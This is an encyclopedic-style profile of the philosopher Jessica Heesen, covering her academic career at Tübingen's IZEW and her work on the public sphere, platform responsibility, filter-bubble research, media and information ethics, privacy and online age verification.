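# Jessica Heesen: from media philosophy to AI ethics at the University of Tübingen

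## Education, academic posts and current positions

Jessica Heesen is a German philosopher who works on media ethics, the philosophy of technology and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Media ethics is the study of how people and organisations ought to conduct public communication, and who is responsible for it. At the University of Tübingen, Heesen leads the research group on all three subjects within the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW), and sits on the centre's three-member board. She has also advised on AI outside the university, mainly through Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network of about 200 members that the federal research ministry and acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, founded in 2017.

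Heesen's work on media led fairly directly to AI. In *Phenomenon Digitization*, a contribution to the crime-prevention website Smart Prevention, she divides digitisation into medialisation and datafication. Medialisation is familiar from daily life, where people carry a phone everywhere and use it to talk to others or book a ticket or a car. Datafication follows from it, because companies and authorities can collect and evaluate the data this activity leaves behind, together with data from sensors in homes and cameras in railway stations. They can use this data to predict, for instance, what kind of crime a neighbourhood will see.

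Search engines analyse behaviour in a similar way to decide what each user sees, which puts AI in the middle of public communication. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Interview Jessica Heesen*, Heesen compares the present infrastructure for AI with a road network owned by large US companies. The public may drive on it, but the owners decide the routes, traffic lights and speed. Heesen argues that society would never accept this on real roads but now treats it as normal online. The systems now favour whatever attracts the most advertising money, and she wants them to favour content that matters for the common good. Media ethicists have long asked similar questions about who selects content for publishers and broadcasters, and in whose interest.

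### Doctorate and habilitation

Heesen's earliest dated step is her doctorate. According to the entry *Heesen, Jessica* in RelBib, a bibliographic database for the study of religion, she wrote her dissertation at the Faculty of Philosophy and History of the University of Stuttgart in 2006. The dissertation studies the concept of the public sphere in an age of interactive media, and the Frankfurt press Humanities Online published it as a 210-page book (Heesen 2008).

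It is unclear what Heesen studied before her doctorate, or where. The biographies from Smart Prevention and from ZKM, the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe, start with the doctorate. RelBib classifies her as a literary scholar as well as a philosopher, which may reflect an earlier degree, but a catalogue label is weak evidence for one.

None of these biographies lists an employer for Heesen between 2006 and 2012, the years after her doctorate. She stayed in the field, publishing the book in 2008 and contributing the article "Computer and Information Ethics" to the second edition of the *Encyclopedia of Applied Ethics* in 2012, but neither publication indicates where she was working.

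By 2013 Heesen was in Tübingen. In *Ein Fels in der Brandung* ("A rock in the surf"), her proposal for a talk at that year's meeting of the German media ethics network Netzwerk Medienethik, she gives the IZEW as her address and "Ethik und Kultur/Sicherheitsethik" (ethics and culture/security ethics) as her department (Heesen, 2013). She already discusses there how the idea of a medium has widened from television, cinema, books and newspapers to information technology that reaches into every part of society.

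According to ZKM's *Jessica Heesen*, Heesen completed her habilitation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. This German post-doctoral qualification gives the right to teach a subject independently at a university, in her case philosophy. The biographical note on Smart Prevention gives the same information and uses the Latin term for this right, *venia legendi*. Neither biography gives the year of her habilitation.

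Heesen's titles suggest that she completed her habilitation between 2013 and 2017, when she was already working in Tübingen. A woman who has completed the habilitation and may teach at a university without holding a chair can call herself *Privatdozentin*, or PD. The 2013 proposal lists Heesen only as "Dr.". IZEW's *Media Ethics in an Interdisciplinary Perspective*, a presentation of the junior research group that she headed from 2013 to 2017, lists her as "PD Dr." and describes the group's projects as still under way. These dates are uncertain because scholars sometimes omit a title and an institute can update a name on an old web page. She had completed the habilitation by 9 July 2020 at the latest, when Smart Prevention's *PD Dr. Jessica Heesen* (2020) appeared, which mentions her habilitation in Karlsruhe.

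### The IZEW and the growth of the research group

The IZEW is an interfaculty centre, and all seven of the university's faculties send delegates to its Scientific Council, according to its annual review, *Jahresrückblick 2025*. Two elected staff representatives and the holders of three chairs (ethics in the life sciences, ethics in medicine, and business and globalisation ethics) also sit on the council. The council elects a board of three to run the centre, and the board chooses one or two of its members as speakers. The centre's research library holds about 51,000 books, articles and chapters and is one of the largest special collections in its field.

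The centre's German name, *Ethik in den Wissenschaften*, means "ethics in the sciences", and the "in" reflects how it works. *Professur (W3) "Ethik der wissenschaftlichen und technologischen Innovation"*, the University of Tübingen's advertisement for a new professorship, describes the ethics of technological innovation as one of the centre's main themes and stresses that the centre works on it in close cooperation with the sciences concerned. In practice this often means a joint project with outside partners, in which the IZEW handles the ethical part and a ministry or foundation provides funding for a few years. Philosophers at such a centre encounter new technology early, even if they didn't set out to study it.

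Heesen's present group began as a junior research group called "Media Ethics in an Interdisciplinary Perspective – Values and Social Cohesion in New Public Spaces", which studied how new forms of public communication affect values and solidarity. According to IZEW's *Research Focus Media Ethics and Information Technology*, Tübingen funded it from 2013 to 2017 with money from the Excellence Initiative, a German programme of extra funding for selected universities. The group belonged to the centre's Department of Ethics and Culture.

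The junior group grew into a "research focus" with the shorter name "Media Ethics and Information Technology", within a department for Society, Culture and Technological Change. According to RelBib, Heesen's leadership of the research focus began in 2017, which fits the end of the junior group. By then it covered a much wider range of subjects. The IZEW lists data privacy, journalism ethics, surveillance technology, the global digital divide, the internet and mental health, big data, and AI. The research focus therefore worked on AI before the term was added to its name.

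The research focus that Heesen heads was renamed between 2021 and the publication of the IZEW's *Jahresrückblick 2023*. In 2021 the Berlin digital conference re:publica still introduced her, in *Jessica Heesen*, as head of the research focus on media ethics and information technology. The *Jahresrückblick 2023* uses the new name, "Medienethik, Technikphilosophie und KI" (media ethics, philosophy of technology and AI). The change was quite possibly part of the IZEW's 2023 reorganisation. RelBib uses the new name for the whole period since 2017, but that looks like a cataloguer's update rather than evidence of an earlier renaming.

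The reorganisation abolished the departments. The IZEW split the one Heesen belonged to, known by the acronym SCRATCH, into four research groups, and then organised the whole centre into six, each led by one person. Mone Spindler, Heesen, Marco Krüger and Wulf Loh, who had organised a symposium in October 2023 looking back on the old department's projects, each became head of a group. Spindler's covers research that builds ethics into the development of technology, Krüger's security ethics, Loh's AI and robotics, and Heesen's media ethics, philosophy of technology and AI. The last two groups both have AI in their names and overlap somewhat, and Heesen and Loh have since led projects together in both.

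Heesen also joined the board in the autumn of 2023. Regina Ammicht Quinn, who had been joint speaker of the IZEW with Thomas Potthast since December 2014, retired in November and gave up her seat. The Scientific Council elected Heesen, Potthast and the medical ethicist Urban Wiesing as the new board, and Potthast remained speaker. The review for 2023 dates this election to "Oktober 2024", which must be a slip, because it also lists Heesen as a board member since November 2023. The likely date is October 2023.

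### From Privatdozentin to professor

Biographies of Heesen give different titles, mostly because some are older than others. In Germany, "Professor" can go with a chair or another established post, but a university can also confer it as a title on a Privatdozentin with a record of research and teaching. The IZEW listed Heesen as "PD Dr." in its review for 2023, as did re:publica for its May 2024 conference. She is "Prof. Dr." in the IZEW's *Jahresrückblick 2024* and in her RelBib entry, which staff last edited on 20 March 2025. Her title therefore probably changed between spring 2024 and early 2025, though a conference biography can be out of date.

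Neither the IZEW nor RelBib gives the date of the award or the type of professorship. The new title does not seem to have come with a new job, since Heesen led the research group and sat on the board both before and after receiving it. She does not hold one of the three chairs that carry an automatic seat on the Scientific Council. The IZEW lists her on the council under the Faculty of Humanities and the centre itself, as it did when she was a Privatdozentin. The professorship that the university advertised, for which eight applicants presented themselves in May 2025, is separate.

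The Science Media Center, a German organisation that puts journalists in touch with researchers, still listed Heesen under her old title, "PD", in its entry *PD Dr. Jessica Heesen* in 2026. The organisation notes that the position shown is the one she held when she last worked with it, so the entry does not contradict the university.

### Positions in late 2026

Heesen's best documented current post is as head of the research group. In May 2026 IZEW's *Research group* listed "Prof. Dr. Jessica Heesen" as lead, with ten other people in the team. Few of them are philosophers in the narrow sense. Matthias Meitzler is a social researcher specialising in the sociology of the body and of death, Maria Pawelec works on deepfakes and disinformation, Ingrid Stapf on children's media ethics, and Markus Spöhrer on digital games and disability. Marta Severo, who heads the information and communication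 department at Paris Nanterre, is in the group on a Humboldt fellowship.

Much of the group lead's job is running externally funded projects. Heesen led or co-led seven of the nine projects that the IZEW listed for the group in 2025. The federal research ministry funded three of these, Baden-Württemberg's science ministry two, and the Hector foundation and the university one each.

After Ammicht Quinn left the IZEW's board, the reviews for 2023, 2024 and 2025 list Heesen, Potthast and Wiesing as its three members.

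Heesen's work on other bodies has mostly concerned education. The IZEW lists her on the steering committee of the Tübingen Center for Digital Education (TüCeDE) for both 2024 and 2025. She is also on the steering committee of TEIFUN, a postdoctoral programme on AI and technology in the teaching of school subjects, and a member of the Future Innovation Space at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute for knowledge media.

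The evidence for Heesen's advisory role on privacy is weaker. *Prof. Dr. Jessica Heesen*, an undated biography from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), lists her in the scientific advisory group of Plattform Privatheit, a privacy research network with funding from the federal research ministry. She does have ties to the network, and spoke on a panel at its annual conference in October 2024, but neither of the IZEW's two lists includes the advisory role. The biography must date from after November 2023, since it mentions her seat on the board. It also still describes her as co-head of the law and ethics working group at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a role that the IZEW listed for 2024 and dropped for 2025. She may well still hold the privacy role in late 2026, but the biography alone is not enough to confirm it.

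Heesen has meanwhile remained active in both of her home disciplines. In September 2024 she led the section on media philosophy at the German Congress of Philosophy, and in February 2025 she and Stapf helped organise a joint conference of Netzwerk Medienethik and the media ethics section of the German communication studies association. Its subject was language in the media, from hate speech and framing to generative AI.

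## The public sphere in network communication

The public sphere is the shared space of communication in which citizens learn about and debate common concerns. Newspapers and broadcasting gave it the form most people know. In her doctoral thesis, Heesen examines what happens to the public sphere when people communicate over networks, where everyone can choose content, respond to it and publish their own. She returns to this question in much of her later work on media.

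### The thesis

Heesen (2008), in *Medienethik und Netzkommunikation* ("Media ethics and network communication"), looks for a concept of the public sphere that suits an individualised media society. Ingrid Stapf's review of the book (2010) sets out the argument with page references, which roughly show its order. Heesen begins with what media are and why ethics needs a concept of the public sphere, distinguishes three kinds of public sphere from about page 36, discusses personal identity on pages 81 and 170, and presents her practical demands in the last thirty pages.

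Heesen starts from the constructivist view that media open up the world to people and shape what they take to be real and how they are inclined to act. She therefore wants a plurality of possible ways of experiencing reality as well as a plurality of opinions. A country with hundreds of channels from across the political spectrum would still fall short of this if its citizens could experience hardly anything except through electronic media.

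Heesen distinguishes three kinds of public sphere based on what media do. People form a picture of reality in the observing public sphere, form their identities in the socialising one, and shape what society does in the political one. The political public sphere exists because citizens of a democracy must be able to check the consequences of action.

Heesen also uses the concept as a standard, combining two democratic principles, that everyone may take part and that participants debate the issues, with universalisation, the ethical test of whether a norm could hold for everyone. A public sphere that leaves out people without internet access fails this test, so a critical public sphere requires closing the digital divide. She had already connected the divide with universalisation in a 2004 article on the World Summit on the Information Society, according to its abstract on the philosophy archive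 PhilArchive.

The title of that article also asks whether there are reasons to demand areas free of information technology, and in the thesis Heesen does demand them. She reconciles this with the wish to connect everyone through a right to "communicative self-determination", which covers speaking and getting information but also refusing to communicate. People could once refuse by not buying a television, but that no longer works when the technology is everywhere. IT-free areas would preserve spontaneity, independence and activity without a purpose.

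Much of the book compares broadcasting with the internet, and Heesen finds the main difference in interactivity. She links internet use to an idea of freedom as independence from all restrictions, and broadcasting to a kind of autonomy that is shaped by norms and depends on context. Legislators made sure that the older mass media served the common good, whereas on the internet individual participants have to take the initiative. Heesen therefore wants institutions that guarantee media freedom, diversity and independence there too. She doesn't expect the internet to replace broadcasting. The internet makes information easier to get, broadcasters have a mandate to provide a forum for public argument, and she thinks the two together can sustain a demanding debate.

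Stapf, who now works in Heesen's group, found this rethinking of the public sphere fundamental for an ethics of the internet, but thought that the book didn't deliver the media ethics promised in its title. She thought it explained too little about protecting young people and how the media regulate themselves. She also thought it neglected online service providers, which are not only individuals, because it relied on law and individual responsibility. She asked how anyone would enforce an IT-free area, and whether such a rule would treat autonomous users as unable to decide for themselves.

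Heesen can partly avoid the problem of enforcement, because she also intends the areas as a thought experiment that helps people imagine other experiences. But she has real areas in mind too, and the problem remains for those. The criticism about providers matters more for her later work. If a search engine decides what each participant sees, participants can hardly secure the common good on their own.

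### The single user at the centre

The junior research group that Heesen led in Tübingen from 2013 took up this problem. According to the IZEW, its programme starts from a link between the public sphere and values. Media ethics and political theory treat the public sphere as a value in itself, and a society also needs public communication to acknowledge any other value. A change in how people communicate in public may therefore affect solidarity, even if nobody intends it to.

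Legislation, broadcasting corporations and editorial staff framed public communication before interactive media, and each brought certain values to it. Viewers who disliked an editorial choice could find out who had made it and under what rules. Interactive media instead centre on individual users, who publish their own opinions and use services that adapt to each user.

Users influence such a system in two ways. In explicit interaction, the user is in control, for instance when typing a query. In implicit interaction, the system automatically analyses the user's behaviour and changes what they see without their deliberate choice. The IZEW gives the personalisation of search queries as an example. Both forms affect what a user takes to be public.

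Suppose two neighbours type "rent control" into the same search engine on the same evening. Their explicit interaction is identical, but the engine has also analysed what each of them clicked on in the past. One has often visited property investment sites and first sees articles on how rent caps discourage building. The other has often visited the pages of a tenants' association and first sees articles on evictions. Neither asked for one-sided results, and nothing on the screen marks them as one-sided.

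The neighbours no longer share the same information, but neither did readers of a conservative and a socialist newspaper. Those readers had picked their papers, knew the leanings of both, and could buy the other one to see what the other side was reading. The neighbours can't look up what the other was shown, and each may take the page for the general state of the debate and assume that the other has seen it too. People in a public debate are supposed to know roughly what the others know, and this premise fails here. When the first neighbour argues without mentioning evictions, the second may suspect bad faith, although the first has never seen the articles.

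The group also looked at how digital media bring people together, for example through lifestyle and consumption. One project was about war on YouTube, and another was about the ethics of exporting information technology to sub-Saharan Africa, which brought the group back to the digital divide.

### Data analysis in place of debate

If systems already record what everyone does, a government might try to read the population's wishes directly from the data. Heesen (2016) takes this idea seriously in *Big Data for a Fairer Democracy?* and gives four reasons in its favour. People often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. For instance, many say that they use the internet mainly for information, but statistics show that pornography is far more popular. Data might also cover marginal groups that the mass media ignore, and make up for falling turnout at elections. Finally, supporters of data-driven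 government promise more neutral and rational decisions.

Heesen's reply depends on what makes communication public in the sense that democratic theory needs. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, she names three features. People take part consciously, choosing topics for their relevance to everyone and considering how their conduct affects others. They expect one another, above all, to speak truthfully and to want to reach an understanding. They also gain orientation by following the mass media, where they learn what other people know and which norms count as valid. The two neighbours who got different search results have lost some of this orientation.

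Data analysis works without any of the three. People leave data behind while they shop, drive or watch television, mostly without thinking about the public. The analysis links these people through correlations, but they don't interact with each other. Heesen calls this a "numerical public", one that does not reflect on its own public character and responsibility.

She gives the example of a viewer with a weakness for superficial entertainment shows. The smart television records the habit, and broadcasters may respond with more such shows for the general public. If asked, the same viewer might have voted for documentaries and news, because a person can love shallow shows and still think that public communication should engage the mind.

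The data record what the viewer did but not what the viewer would defend as right. A government that relied on them would have no access to reasons for change and would tend to confirm existing conditions. This is a good answer to the argument from accuracy, because even though statistics may well describe behaviour better than surveys do, a political decision also depends on what people think ought to happen.

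Heesen sees a second danger, which she calls total politicisation. When every action can feed into public decisions, no private or unpolitical space remains. Medical insurers could use data from a private fitness programme to change their idea of solidarity, and people might start to weigh the political meaning of everything they do. People would also lose their negative freedom of expression, the right not to express an opinion, which is close to the right to refuse communication in the thesis. The threat has grown because systems now infer people's attitudes from their behaviour.

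The comparison is a little uneven, because Heesen measures data analysis against an ideal of public debate while conceding that power struggles often shape actual public spheres. She also does not directly answer the argument about marginal groups, though she could have pointed out that people without devices leave little data either.

Heesen still supports using data analysis. Climate targets already rest on scientific forecasts, and she asks how else anyone could make an informed decision. But she says people must know the limits of data and not give "pure" numbers too much respect, and systems must collect personal data only with informed consent and for a limited purpose. She also wants governments to open their own data to the public, and journalists to bring data analysis into public debate. Citizens could then use figures on traffic or energy use to argue about a policy, and would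 still make the decision themselves.

### Responsibility for the new public sphere

Heesen returned to the role of companies in *Echtzeit-Öffentlichkeiten* ("Real-time public spheres"), an article she wrote with three other researchers (Altmeppen, Bieber et al., 2015). It examines publics that form suddenly on social media during an event and can disappear just as suddenly. Newsrooms then have little time to check anything. After the attack on the Boston Marathon, CNN reported an arrest too early, the German channel n-tv passed the report on to its app users, and the Boston police denied it shortly afterwards.

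The article criticises researchers who write that platforms "intensify" communication or that messages "wander", because such sentences leave out who is acting and therefore who could be responsible. Internet companies decide who gets access to public arenas and what people may do there, but they have not adopted the professional ethics of journalism or the public duties of the media. Altmeppen and colleagues cite Wassmer and Jarren, who analysed the rules that social media providers set. They found that the rules were fragmented, contained imprecise commands and prohibitions, and passed responsibility on to users.

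They propose to raise questions of responsibility earlier, when companies develop their algorithms. They also want to break up monopolies so that providers with a reputation for quality can establish themselves. This partly answers Stapf's criticism. In the thesis, the impulse towards the common good was expected to come from individual participants, but now companies are responsible for it as well.

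Christoph Neuberger, Ulrike Röttger, Stefan Stieglitz and Tanja Thomas joined the same four authors for an article in the journal *Publizistik*, published online in 2018 and in print in 2019. According to the abstract in the University of Tübingen's *Jessica Heesen publishes new article in "Publizistik"* (2019), the article is about how digitisation changes the common good through public communication in the media, and what part responsibility between the different actors plays. The eight authors observe that communication science has given little weight to normative expectations of this kind. They see a need for new ways to classify the ethical problems of a digital society.

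Two of them later developed these terms further. In *Teilhabe* ("Participation"), Altmeppen (2019) cites the joint article and counts the common good among society's basic normative constructs. He holds that its content necessarily remains open, so people have to keep negotiating in public what it requires. If Altmeppen is right, damage to the public sphere is especially serious, because people also need it to work out what they can demand of media companies.

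In *Digitale Verantwortung von Medienunternehmen* ("Digital responsibility of media companies"), Filipović and Altmeppen discuss how companies can commit themselves to values where the law gives no detailed rules. These voluntary commitments look like a weak safeguard on their own, given what Wassmer and Jarren found in the providers' existing rules.

Heesen wrote about regulation in "Responsible freedom: the democratic challenge of regulating online media", a chapter in *The Routledge Companion to Journalism Ethics*, which the University of Tübingen announced in August 2021. Routledge lists the chapter in the book's part on standard setting, alongside chapters on codes of conduct and press self-regulation.

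*Ethik in der öffentlichen digitalen Kommunikation* ("Ethics in public digital communication"; Heesen, 2024) deals with conflicts over freedom of expression and media self-regulation, including disputes about hate speech, truth and algorithmic steering. Heesen's case study is "Die Zerstörung der CDU" ("The destruction of the CDU"), a video in which the YouTuber Rezo attacked Germany's Christian Democrats. The case is apt because a single user set off a national debate that broadcasters and newspapers then had to follow.

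### How far personalisation divides the public

The worry about a divided public depends on whether people really see different content. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes personalisation as a break with the shared information environment of the mass media era, but notes that some scholars doubt the existence of echo chambers, in which people encounter only views like their own.

The evidence on search engines is mixed. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), an audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US elections, cites research in which Democratic and Republican voters chose different queries and Google still gave them a similar, mostly mainstream selection of sources. In other studies, the sources varied considerably with the wording of the query. In Heesen's terms, that variation comes from explicit interaction, and it wouldn't lead to different results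 for two neighbours who typed the same words.

*Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) gives more reason for concern. Its audit found tailored results for queries on the Israel-Palestine conflict. Some earlier audits found no significant personalisation by political profile, but more recent ones suggest that a user's leaning can influence the slant of results, especially in top news listings.

Search may even widen the range of news people see. Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, note that people who reach news through search engines and social media generally see a broader range of it than those who go straight to a news site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment at the Washington Post in which generative AI search increased the information that readers had in common. The data come from the readers of one newspaper,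 so they provide little evidence about people who hardly read news.

According to *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of research, users of heavily curated social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok cluster more by ideology than users of Reddit or Gab. But people choose their platforms, so the curation algorithms may not explain the whole difference.

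Experiments can separate the two, and their results differ. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Guess, Knox and Stewart (2025) built a copy of the YouTube interface and varied how partisan its recommendations were. In four experiments with just under 9,000 users, they detected no short-term polarisation of attitudes, though they couldn't rule out effects from long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

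In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier research on Meta's platforms had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, so the result may not apply to other companies' platforms.

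The study of X concerns a different problem from the one the neighbours have. An algorithm can push opinion in one direction even if everybody sees the same posts, and the problem is then who controls the selection. Heesen makes the same point when she compares AI infrastructure to privately owned roads, and the recent research supports this concern better than it supports a general fear of fragmentation. Her 2016 article is conceptual and doesn't measure how far search results differ. Even where results mostly agree, users lose some orientation because they can't easily check whether they do, but they lose less than the search example suggests.

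### Regulation and freedom of expression

Regulation is an obvious remedy if the problem is the control of selection, but it gives the state influence over public communication. An article in InterMedia, a journal on media policy, warns that lawmakers who fear the harms of the internet may gradually place electronic news media under state tutelage. It also warns of "collateral censorship", in which private companies and their algorithms suppress journalism on the state's behalf.

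*Media freedom in the age of online platforms* describes how European law requires platforms to act against illegal content and also lets them set and enforce their own rules for users' speech. A company that mainly fears penalties for leaving content online has a reason to delete too much. A paper from the Council of Europe adds that new forms of regulation could lead to opaque dealings between politicians, the state and the media.

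Heesen already gives part of her answer in the thesis. She thinks media freedom online needs institutions to protect it, and she doesn't equate freedom with the absence of rules. Mansell (2025) similarly argues in *Freedom of expression on social media must come with responsibility* that society must protect both free expression and the rights of people exposed to hate speech and misinformation. Critics of regulation could accept all this and still object to the state or a large company enforcing the rules.

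The 2015 article's proposal to break up monopolies meets this objection better. With many providers, each private speech code would apply to fewer people, and a government would find it harder to suppress a view by pressuring one company. No public official would have to judge individual posts. The proposal helps less with hate speech, which can also spread on small platforms. Someone still has to decide which hateful posts to remove, and some of the risks the critics describe return whether an authority or a company decides.

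## Media ethics, information ethics and privacy

Anyone who proposes rules for online media has to justify them and say which technologies they cover. In 2013 Heesen thought media ethicists lacked a firm basis for doing either, and she set out the problem in her talk proposal "Ein Fels in der Brandung?" ("A rock in the surf?").

### Unsteady ground

By then the concept of media had widened to include information technology, even in everyday objects. Media ethicists had begun to cover this technology too, often calling their work information ethics. Meanwhile, philosophers and cultural theorists had begun to treat media, or information, as the basis of "everything", including what people can know. Heesen objects that this blurs the subject of media ethics, and that scholars in the disciplines using the wider concept don't explicitly ask what media ought to do.

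Media ethicists largely agree on a list of values that includes media freedom, the public sphere and a duty of care, but Heesen finds the reasons behind the list less secure. It rests on a universal idea of civil rights that also shaped the UN declaration of human rights and liberal constitutions. Many ethicists now doubt such universal foundations and tie values to culture and shared ways of life. Online media may also have changed what people mean by terms they still agree on, such as truthfulness.

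Heesen answers with an argument from freedom. Ethics is about right action, and nobody can act rightly or wrongly without some freedom to act, so every ethical theory has to value that freedom at least indirectly. In media ethics, she takes this to support plurality. The argument has the advantage of needing no shared religion or culture, but it doesn't justify everything on the list. A critic could accept that people need freedom to act and still deny that a newspaper owes its readers balance.

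She also proposes limiting the field to technical media and the means by which people exchange meaningful language. This excludes theories in which everything is a medium. It limits the field's technical expansion less, since almost any networked device could count as a technical medium.

Within these limits, Heesen wants ethicists to study both what people do with media and how media affect people's ability to act morally. For example, a state that censors harmful material or supports public broadcasting steers information so that citizens have "moral" options. Ethicists have to ask when such steering is legitimate.

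### The 2016 handbook

Also in 2013, Heesen wrote the entry on information ethics for a handbook on the ethics of technology. According to the entry's abstract on PhilArchive, the field covers the internet, information management and computer use as a whole, including surveillance and how transparent systems are to their users. In 2016 she edited the *Handbuch Medien- und Informationsethik* ("Handbook of media and information ethics"), a 378-page volume that combines the two fields.

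In *Medienethik im digitalen Zeitalter*, a review of the handbook, Gotlind Ulshöfer (2017) quotes Heesen's definition of the combined field. Under this definition, ethicists evaluate and steer the conduct of individuals, society and institutions so that information and communication technologies take a socially acceptable form. They also examine the responsibility of each person who develops, distributes or uses these technologies.

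If a social network starts to recognise faces in the photos its users upload, steering would include deciding whether the law should allow this and what rules the company should set for itself. The engineer who builds the system and the user who uploads a friend's picture without asking would each bear individual responsibility. The two tasks depend on each other, because even careful users have little influence over a careless company and the law cannot settle every case. By naming institutions, Heesen also includes the service providers that Stapf had missed in her thesis.

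Other people wrote most of the handbook. Stapf wrote on voluntary self-regulation, Altmeppen on advocacy journalism, and Filipović on applied ethics and television entertainment. Heesen wrote the introduction and the article on freedom, in which she develops the value she had relied on in 2013. She describes the public sphere as an exercise of individual and collective freedom that must take account of solidarity.

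Ulshöfer calls the handbook an excellent overview and thinks it shows how media ethics has grown from a professional ethics for journalists into a study of media and information technology in general. She agrees that media ethics and information ethics can no longer be separated. Filipović, writing in the handbook itself, is more sceptical and finds the name "media and information ethics" a very vague description of its topics. Ulshöfer sees this openness as an opportunity because the problems are so varied that they need several approaches.

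Ulshöfer's main criticism is that the handbook has no separate article on justice as a guiding value, as it does for freedom, truth, the public sphere and responsibility, although Heesen clearly has it in mind. Ulshöfer suspects this is because Heesen assumes a largely uncontroversial set of values and builds on the classic topics of media ethics. There is an article on information justice, but it comes near the end, among the special subjects. The criticism is fair, since agreement on the established values can't show that the list is complete. Ulshöfer also notes some overlap between the articles, which she considers unavoidable, and says the field will need to pay more attention to cultural diversity.

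Heesen's later work partly meets both demands. Maria Pawelec, Kerstin Schopp and Heesen wrote a 2021 chapter on information justice in Africa that connects information ethics with Nelson Mandela's thinking, according to IZEW's *Maria Pawelec*. That year the three also edited a journal issue on digitalisation in the Global South with Laura Schelenz. Pawelec had earlier worked on the project about IT exports to sub-Saharan Africa.

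Jana Hecktor, a member of Heesen's group, wrote a chapter on the quality of training data for large language models (IZEW, *Jana Hecktor*). It appeared in 2026 in a volume on the ethics of media and language that Stapf, Heesen and Laura Martena edited.

### Privacy when computers are everywhere

The handbook covers privacy in two places. An article on privacy appears under "problematic content", alongside propaganda and pornography, where the harm typically comes from publishing something about a person. Surveillance and informational self-determination appear under the challenges of information technology, where people can be harmed even if nobody publishes anything. German constitutional law recognises informational self-determination as a person's right to decide who learns and uses their personal data.

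Heesen had worked on this kind of privacy since at least 2007, when she and Oliver Siemoneit wrote about ubiquitous computing, in which computers are built into everyday surroundings. People who order something online can at least read the form before they send it, but passengers in a station full of sensors have no such form and can't realistically check what each device records, so they have to trust the system or stay away.

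According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Heesen and Siemoneit argue that global IT networks need people's trust to become established in society. They count a system's ability to protect privacy among the most important criteria for its social acceptability. They also examine how society can take part in developing the technology. Trust alone would be a poor criterion because people sometimes trust systems that spy on them, while privacy protection at least gives them a reason to trust a system.

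The database csauthors lists three more papers by Heesen from these years, well before she led a research group, all at meetings of computer scientists or meetings on philosophy and computing. In 2007 she wrote about strategies for using ubiquitous communication services freely and with self-determination. In 2008 she wrote one paper on social networks as a data protection problem and another on how far trust and reputation can be modelled.

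In his article in the handbook, which Ulshöfer quotes, Andreas Kaminski describes "parallel communication" as one way to give users more control. Users can exchange information with the system, its developers and one another, and so regain some insight and influence. Kaminski sees a limit where a system has become opaque even to its developers, in which case people might have to question whether to use it at all.

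The IZEW studied privacy on a larger scale in Forum Privatheit, which it lists among the group's projects for 2013 to 2021. Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025) describe the forum in *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen* as an attempt to develop a modern understanding of privacy and self-determination from technology, law, economics, the humanities and the social sciences. In 2021 it became Plattform Privatheit, which has continued the work with more projects.

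Heesen also co-edited two volumes on privacy. *Aufwachsen in überwachten Umgebungen* (2021), with Stapf, Ammicht Quinn, Michael Friedewald and Nicole Krämer, is about the privacy of children growing up under surveillance. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Demokratie und Privatheit*, with Friedewald, Alexander Roßnagel, Krämer and Jörn Lamla, connects privacy with AI and democracy. Editors don't necessarily agree with every chapter, so the books are better evidence of her interests than of her views.

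By 2025 the problem of the passenger in the station applied to most of digital life. Friedewald and three colleagues argue that large digital infrastructures have to process personal data to function, and can't make this depend on what each individual consents to. Self-determination is then reduced to accepting or refusing digital life as a whole, and many people can't realistically refuse. Heesen did not co-write this argument, but she had made a similar point about refusing communication in her thesis. She contributed a chapter to the volume, written with seven others, on privacy protection that takes account of diversity.

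Diversity was also the subject of WeNet, or "The Internet of Us", a project that the group worked on from 2019 to 2023. *Towards Open Diversity-Aware Social Interactions*, a preprint from the project that Heesen co-wrote, came out in March 2025. Idiap's *Publications of Jessica Heesen sorted by first author* lists another result of the project, an article called *The Internet of Us*, for 2026. That article has more than a dozen authors, so it is weak evidence of Heesen's own position. The subject raises a privacy problem because a system can adapt to differences between its users only if it has data about them.

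### Age checks for everyone

The same difficulty arises with children, since a service can't treat them differently unless it knows who they are. In 2026 Heesen published a chapter on age verification in metaverses with Pawelec, Matthias Meitzler, Marina Steenbergen, Thomas Kunz and Ulrich Waldmann. Metaverses are lasting virtual worlds where many people meet in real time, usually through avatars. The chapter covers the ethics, law and security of age checks, subjects also covered by PriMeta, the group's metaverse project from 2024 to 2027.

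In *Online-Altersverifikation zur Gewährleistung des Minderjährigenschutzes*, Kunz and Waldmann (2025), security researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (SIT), distinguish two reasons for checking a user's age. Some services must keep out people below a certain age. Others admit minors but need to know whether a child is under 16, because parents must then be involved in consenting to the data processing. In practice, minors can easily open an account without their parents' agreement.

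German law restricts young people's access to some content more strictly than their access to platforms as a whole. According to the internet industry association eco (2026), providers must restrict content that endangers young people to adults, using age verification and a closed user group. For content that could merely impair a child's development, they can choose milder measures, such as a label that youth protection software recognises. Many social media platforms set their own minimum age of 13, but no specific law requires them to check it.

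The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, adds that platforms open to minors must take suitable precautions to protect young people's privacy as well as their safety. Under the law, one such precaution is technical age verification for user-uploaded videos and other audiovisual material, which means platforms have to protect children's data while finding out more about them.

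The conflict also affects adults, because a provider has to check everyone's age to keep children out. If it asks for an identity card, adults lose their anonymity, and anyone who obtains the records could link their real names to everything they do in the virtual world. If it asks only for a date of birth, it collects less data but protects children less reliably, because they can enter a false date.

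Martin Steinebach (2026), in *Datensparsame Altersverifikation*, describes a way to soften the conflict. A body that already knows a person's age confirms to the service only that the person belongs to a certain age group. The service doesn't learn the exact age, and the user can remain anonymous to it. This is better than sending an identity card to every platform, though people still have to trust the body that issues the confirmation, and anyone who can't get one is excluded from the service.

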